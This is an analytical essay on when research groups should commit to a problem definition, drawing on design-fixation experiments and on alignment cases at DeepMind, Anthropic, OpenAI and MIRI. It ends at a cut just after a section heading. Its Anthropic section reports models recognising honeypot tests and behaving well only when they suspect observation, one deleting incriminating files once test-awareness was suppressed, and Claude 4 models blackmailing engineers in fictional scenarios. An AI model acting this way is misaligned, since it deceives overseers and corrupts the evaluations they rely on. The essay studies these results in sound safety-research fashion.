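Withholding examples doesn't prevent fixation, because people also fixate on their own first idea. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes an experiment in which about 120 college students designed a spill-proof cup or a bicycle rack. Half first saw an example, the other half first drew their own design, and then everyone had 30 minutes to think of more. The students without an example produced more concepts, but these resembled their own first design more than the other group's concepts resembled the example. In a second half-hour, the researchers gave everyone prompts meant to push them in new directions, and both groups fixated less. A research head who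 starts a project without showing the team any existing approaches may therefore find that the team becomes attached to the first idea someone proposes.

The size of these effects is hard to estimate. The review *Inspiration and fixation* found that 25 studies with a similar approach had varied 14 different things, with very different results. Studies commonly find that people produce fewer ideas after seeing an example. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues propose that people who have seen no example may produce more ideas simply because they describe each one in less detail, which leaves them more time.

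These experiments also bear only indirectly on when to define a problem, because a task like designing a cup that doesn't spill is already a clear problem, even if it has many solutions. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso point out that researchers have mostly studied how people generate solutions, although people can also fixate earlier, on one interpretation of the task. They add that fixation may be useful. In aerospace or pharmaceuticals, for example, a changed design may have to be tested and certified again, so repeating an old feature may be wise even if nobody remembers the reason for it. Searching a small area systematically may also lead to original ideas once the obvious ones have run out, and an observer who watched only the first hour could mistake this persistence for fixation.

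### The same wishes as requirements or as ideas

Managers often give a team a list of what a solution should do. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, tested whether calling the items on such a list "ideas" or "requirements" affects how creative the resulting designs are. They listed 25 desired features for a health and fitness app. One group of participants read them as ideas, such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Another group read them as requirements, with "shall" instead of "might". Everyone then had an hour to design the app on paper. Two judges graded each design from 1 to 5 for originality and for practicality, without knowing which list its designer had used.

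The first experiment involved 42 postgraduates at Lancaster University, and an earlier paper, *Requirements fixation*, had reported its results for originality. The second involved 34 postgraduates at the University of Oulu in Finland, and its requirements were also sorted into five levels of priority.

| Experiment | What the list was called | Designs | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
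| Lancaster | Ideas | 21 | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Lancaster | Requirements | 21 | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Oulu | Ideas | 17 | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Oulu | Prioritised requirements | 17 | 2.06 | 3.12 |

Mohanani and colleagues measure the size of these differences with Cliff's δ. To calculate it, one compares every design *x* in one group with every design *y* in the other:

δ = (number of pairs with *x* > *y* − number of pairs with *x* < *y*) / (*n*₁*n*₂)

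A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 or −1 means every design in one group scores higher than every design in the other. For originality, δ was −0.49 at Lancaster (95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.13) and −0.43 at Oulu (−0.71 to −0.05), both favouring the "ideas" group. Based on the Lancaster grades, a randomly chosen "ideas" design would be more original than a randomly chosen "requirements" design in about 66% of cases and less original in about 16%. For practicality, δ was 0.41 and 0.46 in favour of requirements. These are large differences for a change of wording, but the intervals are wide, so the true effects could be small.

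The people with requirements produced designs that were less original but easier to use in practice. A manager should want that result if the requirements are right, but a team with the wrong requirements will do competent work on the wrong thing.

The reason for the effect is less clear. Mohanani and colleagues expected people to take a "requirement" too seriously, fixate on the list and become less original. Participants rated the list as more important when it consisted of requirements. But contrary to the researchers' expectation, these ratings helped explain why the designs were more practical and did not clearly explain why they were less original.

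To see what people were thinking, Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021), in *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, gave the prioritised requirements to 21 pairs of designers and recorded them talking. Eighteen of the designers were professional developers at one company, with an average of 5.6 years of experience. The researchers had made many of the requirements inconsistent, overcomplicated or badly thought out to provoke scepticism. The pairs questioned some of the requirements, but they tended to accept them and their priorities as given, and to reject newer ideas. Every pair received requirements, so we can't tell from the recordings how the same people would have treated a list of ideas.

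The randomised experiments have several other weaknesses. The participants were students who had some experience of software development but none of health apps, and experts may be more sceptical of a list. One of the two judges at Lancaster was also the study's first author. Above all, an original design for a fitness app does little harm if it fails. Mohanani and colleagues say that their results may not apply to systems with strict legal or technical limits, such as aeronautical software. They suggest that managers keep the word "requirement" for wishes that are important and well supported by evidence, rather than rename all their requirements "ideas".

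### Art students who were slow to start

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied people who, unlike the app designers, had to decide for themselves what to work on. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how 31 art students came one by one to a studio that held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on an empty table and drew them within an hour.

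About half of the students quickly chose their objects and sketched an outline. The others spent most of the hour deciding what to draw. Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting* (2026) reports that some of them were still moving the objects around after 50 minutes and finished in a panic. A panel of art critics nevertheless judged the slow group's drawings more original. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called the slow approach *problem finding* and the quick one *problem solving*.

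Five years after the students had graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them. Of the 11 who had ranked lowest on problem finding, eight had given up art, while those who had ranked highest were still painting. The result is striking for an hour-long drawing task, but the group was small and the students chose how long to explore. Perhaps those who cared most about art were more willing both to keep rearranging the still life and to live on a low income. If so, making a hurried student wait 50 minutes might not have improved the drawing. The art world also rewards originality, so a habit that helps a painter may not help someone whose work has to be correct.

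Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. They found a correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), which means that one accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The results varied widely between studies, partly depending on the participants' ages and the field in which they had to find problems.

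Even this modest figure depends partly on one unusual study. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, Abdulla's 2016 dissertation on the same data, mentions a 1978 study with 2,636 participants and a correlation of 0.99, which is almost unheard of in psychology. Without it, the overall correlation falls to 0.196. Abdulla also notes that in 1976 Bouchard and Drauden, using a method similar to Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's, found a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them.

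These correlations don't show that delay causes better work. When a study included training, Abdulla used only the relationship measured before the training. Many of the 40 studies also had little to do with timing, because the search included research on problem posing and problem generation, where a person can score well by thinking of good problems quickly. The findings support hiring people who are good at finding problems more than telling everyone to start later.

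### Managers who began with a solution

Organisational decisions matter more than a drawing but are harder to study carefully. Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, spent about twenty years collecting them and interviewing people who had taken part. In *Surprising but True* (1999) he analysed 356 decisions by medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. About half had failed, mostly because the organisation never carried the decision out or later abandoned it. Nutt traced the failures to managers who imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives and used their power to push the plan through. In two out of three decisions, managers used tactics that were prone to fail. They did better when they explained why action was needed, set objectives, searched widely and involved the people affected.

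*Decisive* (Chip and Dan Heath, 2013) gives figures from an earlier set of decisions that Nutt studied. The organisation considered more than one option in only 29% of the 168 decisions. Decisions about whether to do a single thing failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% for decisions between two or more options. Only about 49 decisions involved two or more options, so the difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way.

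Nutt's book *Why Decisions Fail* (2002) includes a case of careful analysis applied to too narrow a question. Shell wanted to get rid of the Brent Spar, a floating oil store in the North Sea. It compared the costs and risks of several methods, chose to sink the Brent Spar in the deep Atlantic, and got the British government's approval. In 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied it, German drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. The engineering may well have been sound, and Greenpeace later apologised for greatly overestimating how much oil was on board. But Shell had not sufficiently considered whether the public would accept the plan. In Schrader and colleagues' terms, Shell had treated a problem with level 2 ambiguity as if its list of variables were complete.

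Nutt's results probably exaggerate the harm of settling on one idea early. Managers may impose a solution because they are in a crisis or already expect resistance, and either could make a decision fail anyway. The people he interviewed usually knew how things had turned out, which may have affected how they remembered the start of the decision. His main measure of success was whether the organisation adopted a decision and kept to it. Staff may resist a good idea because their boss forced it on them and support a mediocre one because they helped to choose it. This matters for alignment research because a group can support a project to the end and still answer the wrong question.

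### Research communities that agree too soon

A whole field can also settle too early, even when no manager forces it to. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model he adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In a simple model, doctors choose between an old treatment, which they know works exactly half the time, and a new one, which works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give it to a batch of patients, and the rest use the old one. All the doctors then use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If every doctor's belief drops below 0.5, nobody tries the new treatment again,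 so no further evidence about it can appear and the community keeps using the old treatment, even if the new one is better.

How easily this happens depends on how much a batch of results tells the doctors. Suppose that the new treatment works with probability 0.5 + ε if it is the better one and 0.5 − ε if it is the worse one. After *s* successes and *f* failures, a doctor multiplies the odds that it is better by

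((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(*s* − *f*)

If ε is 0.001 and the new treatment really is better, it works for 501 of every 1,000 patients on average. By chance, though, about one in ten batches of 1,000 patients will have 480 successes or fewer. With exactly 480 successes, *s* − *f* is −40 and the odds shrink by about 15%. A doctor whose belief was 0.53 would then be at 0.49 and give up on the better treatment.

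If all the doctors see each other's results, one unlucky batch can discourage all of them at once. If each sees only the results of two neighbours in a ring, a misleading result spreads slowly, while others keep testing and may correct it. Zollman found that less connected communities were more likely to reach the right answer but took longer.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses research on stomach ulcers as an example of a scientific community settling on an answer too early. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found none in their stomachs, and most researchers turned to acid as the explanation. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria did cause ulcers. Zollman found that poor communication can protect a community from settling too early, and so can stubborn scientists,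 who start with strong beliefs. But a community with both did badly because its members went on disagreeing for too long.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by running Zollman's first model with many other settings. They found that less communication helped only in a small range of cases, where the community was small, the treatments were almost equally good and each batch had few patients for detecting so small a difference. In other cases, well-connected communities did about as well or better, and they were faster. For example, if the new treatment works 55% of the time instead of 50.1%, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 patients will make it look worse than the old one, so there are few misleading results to spread.

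Their reply greatly weakens the case for keeping research groups apart, but a community can still drop a good approach after misleading early results if nobody has a reason to test it again. Larger studies would make that less likely too, and they don't require anyone to hide their results.

### The cost of leaving the question open

Much less research measures the harm of defining a problem too late. Schrader and colleagues warn about development groups that wander, citing a 1986 study by McDonough and Leifer, but give no figures from it. More usefully, they reason that a manager who can list the tasks in advance can also split them between specialists, write job descriptions and check results against a plan. Instructions for an ambiguous problem, such as "understand market needs", do not specify what to produce, so specialists cannot easily divide the work until the problem is defined.

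Speech recognition shows how much a field may gain by settling on a definition of its problem. In a 1969 letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, the engineer John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that people in the field built devices without running experiments that anyone could learn from. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began to fund the work on different terms. Research groups trained their systems on the same recordings, and a government laboratory tested the systems on recordings the groups had not seen. *50 Years of Data Science* (David Donoho, 2017) describes this arrangement, which the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method.

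The score was the *word error rate*, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S* is the number of words the system replaced with other words, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the speaker said. If a system replaces two words, misses one and adds one in a 20-word sentence, its error rate is 20%.

In Liberman's experience, error rates on such tasks usually fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit, mostly through many small improvements. On recorded telephone conversations, good systems had error rates above 40% in the mid-1990s. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported a rate of about 6%, roughly the same as professional transcribers, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. The shared tasks do not explain all of this progress, because computers also became much faster and researchers had far more recordings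 to train on. There is also no field of speech recognition without shared tasks to compare against. Still, it is hard to see how dozens of groups could have built on each other's small improvements without a common way to measure them.

The shared score also had a drawback. *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates* (Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan, 1996) argued that a fundamentally new approach will often do worse at first than a well-tuned old one, so researchers who have to lower the error rate every year will avoid it. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan had a personal interest in this argument, since they worked on neural networks when most of the field used other methods. Fifteen years later, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used deep neural networks to cut the error rate on a standard test of telephone speech by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, and the field soon adopted them. The shared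 score may have delayed this change, but it also made the improvement hard to dismiss.

Speech recognition could use a fixed score because people already knew roughly what they wanted the machine to do, which was to write down the words someone had said. The remaining question was how to do it.

### From students, firms and simulations to alignment groups

Fixation could be weaker or stronger in alignment researchers than in students with an hour to design a cup. It could be weaker because researchers have months to notice a mistake and colleagues who can point it out. It could be stronger because researchers build software, publish papers and make their reputations around a framing, while the students in these experiments had nothing comparable to lose by starting again. The direction of the effect probably carries over, because it appears in different tasks and with some professionals.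 The sizes do not carry over, so a δ of −0.49 for the originality of fitness apps cannot be used to estimate how much a list of requirements would narrow a research programme.

The measures of success carry over even less well to alignment research. Judges and critics can rate the originality of an app or a drawing, but an original definition of alignment may be wrong. In most of these experiments, giving people more structure did not reduce the practicality or quality of their work, and sometimes improved it. The evidence is therefore a good reason to expect that early commitment reduces the number of framings a group considers, but a much weaker reason to expect that it leads the group to choose a worse one. Whether the group's choice is worse depends on how good the first framing was.

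Zollman's model partly fits alignment. Alignment has many small subfields whose experiments can have noisy results, so some may fall within the narrow range where agreement comes too soon, though nobody has measured where they fall. The doctors in the model, however, know both treatments and agree on what counts as recovery, so they face uncertainty but no ambiguity. The model can therefore help a funder ask whether the field dropped a technique after too few tests, but it cannot help researchers who disagree about what the technique is supposed to achieve.

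For the same reason, the lesson from speech recognition applies best to the parts of alignment where people already agree on the goal. If several groups want to detect hidden behaviours that another team has deliberately trained into models, they can share the models and count how often each method finds the behaviours. They will learn little from this count about hidden behaviours that nobody trained in deliberately.

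A manager has to weigh the time spent looking for a better framing against the work that a wrong one would waste. Suppose a team of six could spend one month on this search before starting a twelve-month project. The search takes 6 person-months, and a project with the wrong framing wastes 72. If the search would always reveal a bad framing, it saves time on average when the chance of a bad framing exceeds 6/72, or about 8%. If it would reveal only one bad framing in four, the chance has to exceed 33%. The threshold is also 33% if the search would always reveal a bad framing but the team would notice the mistake anyway after three months of ordinary work, because only 18 person-months are then at stake. None of the studies gives these numbers for alignment, but a team can often estimate when it would notice a mistake by asking how soon its first experiment could show that it has the wrong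 problem.

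## Alignment projects that committed early and projects that stayed open

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it had been too slow to test the approach. Its account is one of the most detailed by an alignment group of a commitment it regretted. Anthropic and OpenAI also had trouble after committing to a test, a training target or a deadline. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had more freedom to follow their interests, but that also went badly.

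### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

When a language model processes a word, its activity at any one layer is a list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*(*x*), made up mostly of zeros, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it. The team trained its autoencoders to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₀

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activity, ‖*f*(*x*)‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in *f*(*x*), and λ is the penalty for each nonzero entry.

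In April 2024 the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to train sparse autoencoders on larger models and to do more basic research on the autoencoders. Nobody had a list of a language model's true features to check the results against, so the team compared designs by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activity and how many entries were active. It preferred a design that rebuilt the activity more accurately with the same number of active entries.

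Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models with *Gemma Scope* (2024). Training them took over 20% of the computation used for GPT-3, and the stored model activity came to more than 22,000 terabytes. They wrote at the time that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, but they used a score anyway. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalled the attitude in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025): "this is a number and we can try to do better on this." He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

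The team then asked whether autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their results in March 2025, in the report that Sharkey thinks put the field into a crisis. They tested methods for detecting whether a user means harm, even if the user has added a *jailbreak*, text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The simplest method is a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in *x*. The alternative was a probe that used only a few entries of *f*(*x*). Smith and colleagues expected this sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few readable concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

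The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

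The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single entry of *f*(*x*) could not fit the training examples. With about 20 entries it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activity *x̂*. It scored less than 0.002 below the probe on *x* on familiar prompts but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had lost information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

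Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified changing direction, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare with. Their study and Smith's are not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

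The DeepMind team cut back its basic research on autoencoders but kept the tool, which had been useful for finding things nobody was looking for. For example, one of the autoencoder entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. Nanda summarizes that autoencoders are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

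A reader of the report objected that the task was unfair to the autoencoder, because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when researchers start with a human concept and clean examples of it, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts that the network itself uses. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They list several possible reasons the autoencoder lost, including that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the network's own concepts, and they are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who commented on the report, thought that people who had hoped autoencoders would give a complete and accurate account of a network should change their minds. He had less reason to be disappointed because he had only treated them as a rough way to group a network's activity.

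The evidence against the way sparse autoencoders are scored is stronger than the evidence against the autoencoders themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. The artificial features pointed in random directions, which may not be true of real ones. Still, a team whose autoencoder accounted for more of the variation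 could easily have believed it was finding more features when it was not.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind team writes that it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured itself by practical tasks. This is plausible, but the harmful-intent experiment used the Gemma Scope autoencoders, so some of the engineering of 2024 had to come first. The team could probably have tried a smaller version of the experiment before it trained hundreds of autoencoders. It had treated its problem as one of uncertainty, with a known score to improve, when it did not know what a better score would allow anyone to do.

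### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic had a different problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in September 2025. The company used *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, which had worked on earlier models. One gives the model a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of one set of honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 it was given, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it seemed to be facing a test.

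A simple calculation shows why the score could fall without the model becoming safer. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, and that it misbehaves at a rate *m* in the rest. Then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − *r*) × *m*

If *m* stays at 11% while *r* rises from 20% to 80%, measured misbehaviour drops from 8.8% to 2.2%, even though the test and the model's conduct in situations it takes to be real stay the same. The drop reflects a change in how the score relates to that conduct.

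Counting only the scenarios in which the model did not mention a test would have done little to repair the evaluation. Fewer than 20 scenarios would have remained, and a model that misbehaved as often as Sonnet 4 would get through 20 without misbehaving about one time in ten, so a clean record would mean little. The model might also recognise a test without saying so.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. They recorded its internal activity on two sentences, one saying that the assistant was undergoing testing and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. They subtracted one record from the other and used the difference as a direction for "being tested". Then they reran the honeypots while pushing the model's activity in the opposite direction at every word. They made four directions this way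 and took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero. The model never misbehaved when the researchers pushed along ten random autoencoder directions as a check. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the normal model emphatically refused to delete them and did not mention a test. It deleted them when the researchers suppressed one of the directions, which suggests that the normal model had recognised the test without saying so.

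The 8% figure is roughly the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers chose the strength of the push by trial and error, so it isn't an estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. With only 100 scenarios, it is also too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to tell the two apart. In another test, with 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time. Suppressing its recognition of the test raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

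Researchers drew different conclusions. Google DeepMind's team wrote that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness", though it noted that the suppressed direction might itself contain something related to misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that recognising the tests explains part of the improvement but not all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, agrees, and points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, was less sure. It told Anthropic that it could not rule out that recognising the tests had contributed to the low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). In Anthropic's experiments, the size of the effect depended heavily on the scenario, which supports a middle view.

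The problem became visible before release, because the model mentioned tests more and more often during training. According to Google DeepMind's essay, Anthropic's researchers began the experiment that measured the effect because they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not to meet a milestone. This open-ended experiment helped to show how badly a fixed test had stopped working.

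The test itself also became less useful. A few weeks later, in a passage Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic said it would not report full results from a related set of scenarios for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model also recognised them and Anthropic no longer trusted them to represent real situations. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, although this had so far only modestly affected its behaviour.

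### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic explained another reason to doubt the 0% more fully the following year. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose that the company had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but no other released models, on scenarios similar in structure to its honeypots. This training may have helped Sonnet 4.5 pass, and may also have taught it to recognise the tests. Anthropic had already suspected that the recognition was related to its wider safety training on similar behaviour.

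After the Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, an obvious first step was to train on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 such examples and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed the right action, the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. The honeypots involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

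They then improved the examples by having the assistant explain its values as it refused. This reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training data brought it down to about 1%. Anthropic also has an automated auditor, a model that plays out many other situations and grades how the tested model behaves. Training on the imitation honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in these separate audits. It had made the honeypots less able to detect a problem that was still there.

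The alternative that worked better looked much less like the test. In these examples, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, but the assistant faces no temptation itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19%.

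So the honeypots were still useful for comparing methods, as long as nobody trained the model on close copies of them. But the researchers compared many datasets on the same three honeypots, so luck may have helped the top-scoring dataset a little. The audits are a partial check on this, but Anthropic designed them as well. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that they worked mainly with two sizes of model and do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

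Here the company mistakenly treated the problem as a particular set of scenarios instead of a broader failure in how the model behaves when it acts on its own. It lost less time than DeepMind did in its year on autoencoders, because each training experiment was fairly quick and an independent measure already existed. But two released models had gone through the narrow training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, in situations unlike those it was trained on.

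### Superalignment's four-year goal

OpenAI's Superalignment team set a deadline rather than a measure of progress. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work.

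The goal had a precise deadline, mid-2027, but was otherwise vague. Because the field disagrees about what "solved" means, the deadline could have arrived without any agreement on whether the team had succeeded. The team had not fixed its methods, however. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi praised its stated willingness to learn and change its approach, but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

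OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months into a planned four years and before anyone could find out whether its approach would work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept its promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Five people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that getting computing power became harder after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

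This explanation of the team's end doesn't depend on the deadline. A team with the same people and no date would have faced the same shortage and the same conflict, and there is no report that the company closed the team for missing a milestone. The deadline may still have attracted researchers and helped to win the promise of computing power. It may also have pushed the team towards ideas that needed a lot of computing power, which would have made the shortage more damaging. Separating these effects would require knowing what the team had planned for its first year and which experiments it dropped for lack of resources. Leike and the unnamed sources in Fortune are informative about the resources, but people who have worked on a project are more likely to blame a lack of support than a bad plan.

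A manager can learn from this case that a promise of resources needs dates and amounts as much as a research goal does. The case is poor evidence about whether ambitious deadlines help or harm alignment research.

### MIRI's open-ended programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, was known for mathematical work on what it would mean for a machine to reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved much of its effort to new research directions, which by its own account relied much more on hands-on programming than its earlier work had.

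MIRI's programme left more open than any of the company projects. According to a comment in the discussion of its 2018 description, MIRI wanted its researchers to follow whatever directions they found most compelling, treat explaining their work as secondary, and not worry about making their ideas persuasive or easy to defend. The institute also kept the results private by default. This gave its researchers the kind of protected conversation that Lester and Piore recommend for ambiguous problems, though it kept out most outsiders, who were included in the conversations Lester and Piore describe.

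MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress and said the institute was considering changes to its strategy. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote more bluntly that the programme had "largely failed". According to MIRI, he explained that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute would scale the work back and look for new approaches.

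This was a judgement about the programme's prospects, made by the people who had started it. They cited no public experiment that had refuted an idea, and outsiders could not check their judgement because they had seen so little of the research. The programme ran for nearly four years, and its cost is hard to estimate. MIRI expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, but that was the budget for the whole institute, which was also continuing its older mathematical work and publishing some of it.

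Lack of money does not seem to have been the cause, since MIRI described its funding as good. The pandemic could have contributed only at the end, because the programme was already three years old when the institute moved most of its operations to rural areas in March 2020. MIRI also said it was largely happy with the new ways of working. Secrecy is a more likely cause. Ben Pace, a commenter on the 2018 plans, thought keeping research closed by default was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field. He didn't say it would make the research itself worse, but it probably meant fewer people could point out mistakes. The problem may also simply have been too hard for any small group, however it organised its work.

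It is unclear whether the programme failed because it was too open. MIRI's leaders had been most excited about these directions, so they may have committed to a view of the problem in 2017 and left open only the details and the schedule. If so, MIRI resembles DeepMind's team more than it first appears to. DeepMind's researchers had a number that kept improving and MIRI's had their own sense of progress, but neither group could tell from this whether it was working on the right thing.

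### What so few cases can establish

These cases cannot show how often early commitment fails, because nobody chose them at random. A team whose first definition of its problem turned out well has little reason to publish how it chose that definition. If ten other teams committed to a measure in 2024 and it served them well, they would not appear here. Many open-ended projects also end without a public announcement, and MIRI's is known mainly because the institute told its supporters about it.

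The accounts also come from a small circle of people. Leike, who led Superalignment, co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why* with Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI in 2020, and Sam Marks, who commented on DeepMind's negative results, among others. They have been able to learn from each other's experience, but they may also have come to interpret it in the same way. DeepMind's team has an interest in its own story too, since it now urges other researchers to test their work on practical tasks. A commenter on its essay doubted the lesson, arguing that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that asking researchers to do so steers them away from such discoveries.

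The experiments in these cases are more trustworthy than the accounts of the projects, because other researchers can repeat the experiments. They can train autoencoders on artificial data, as Korznikov and colleagues did, or train a model on imitation honeypots and audit it separately. One good experiment is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that a falling rate of misbehaviour on a fixed test means a model is behaving better elsewhere. The only evidence about Superalignment and MIRI is testimony, so the rival explanations of what happened there remain open.

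The cases differ most in how soon each group got evidence that could count against its view of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues could compare their honeypots with separate audits. DeepMind's team ran a comparable check only after months of improving its score, and MIRI's leaders relied on their own judgement for nearly four years. This fits the idea that the delay before such a check matters more than whether a group commits early or stays open. But the projects also differed in size, difficulty and secrecy, and an early check is easier to arrange for a training method than for a theory of how machines reason.

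## Choosing between planning, learning by trial and parallel attempts

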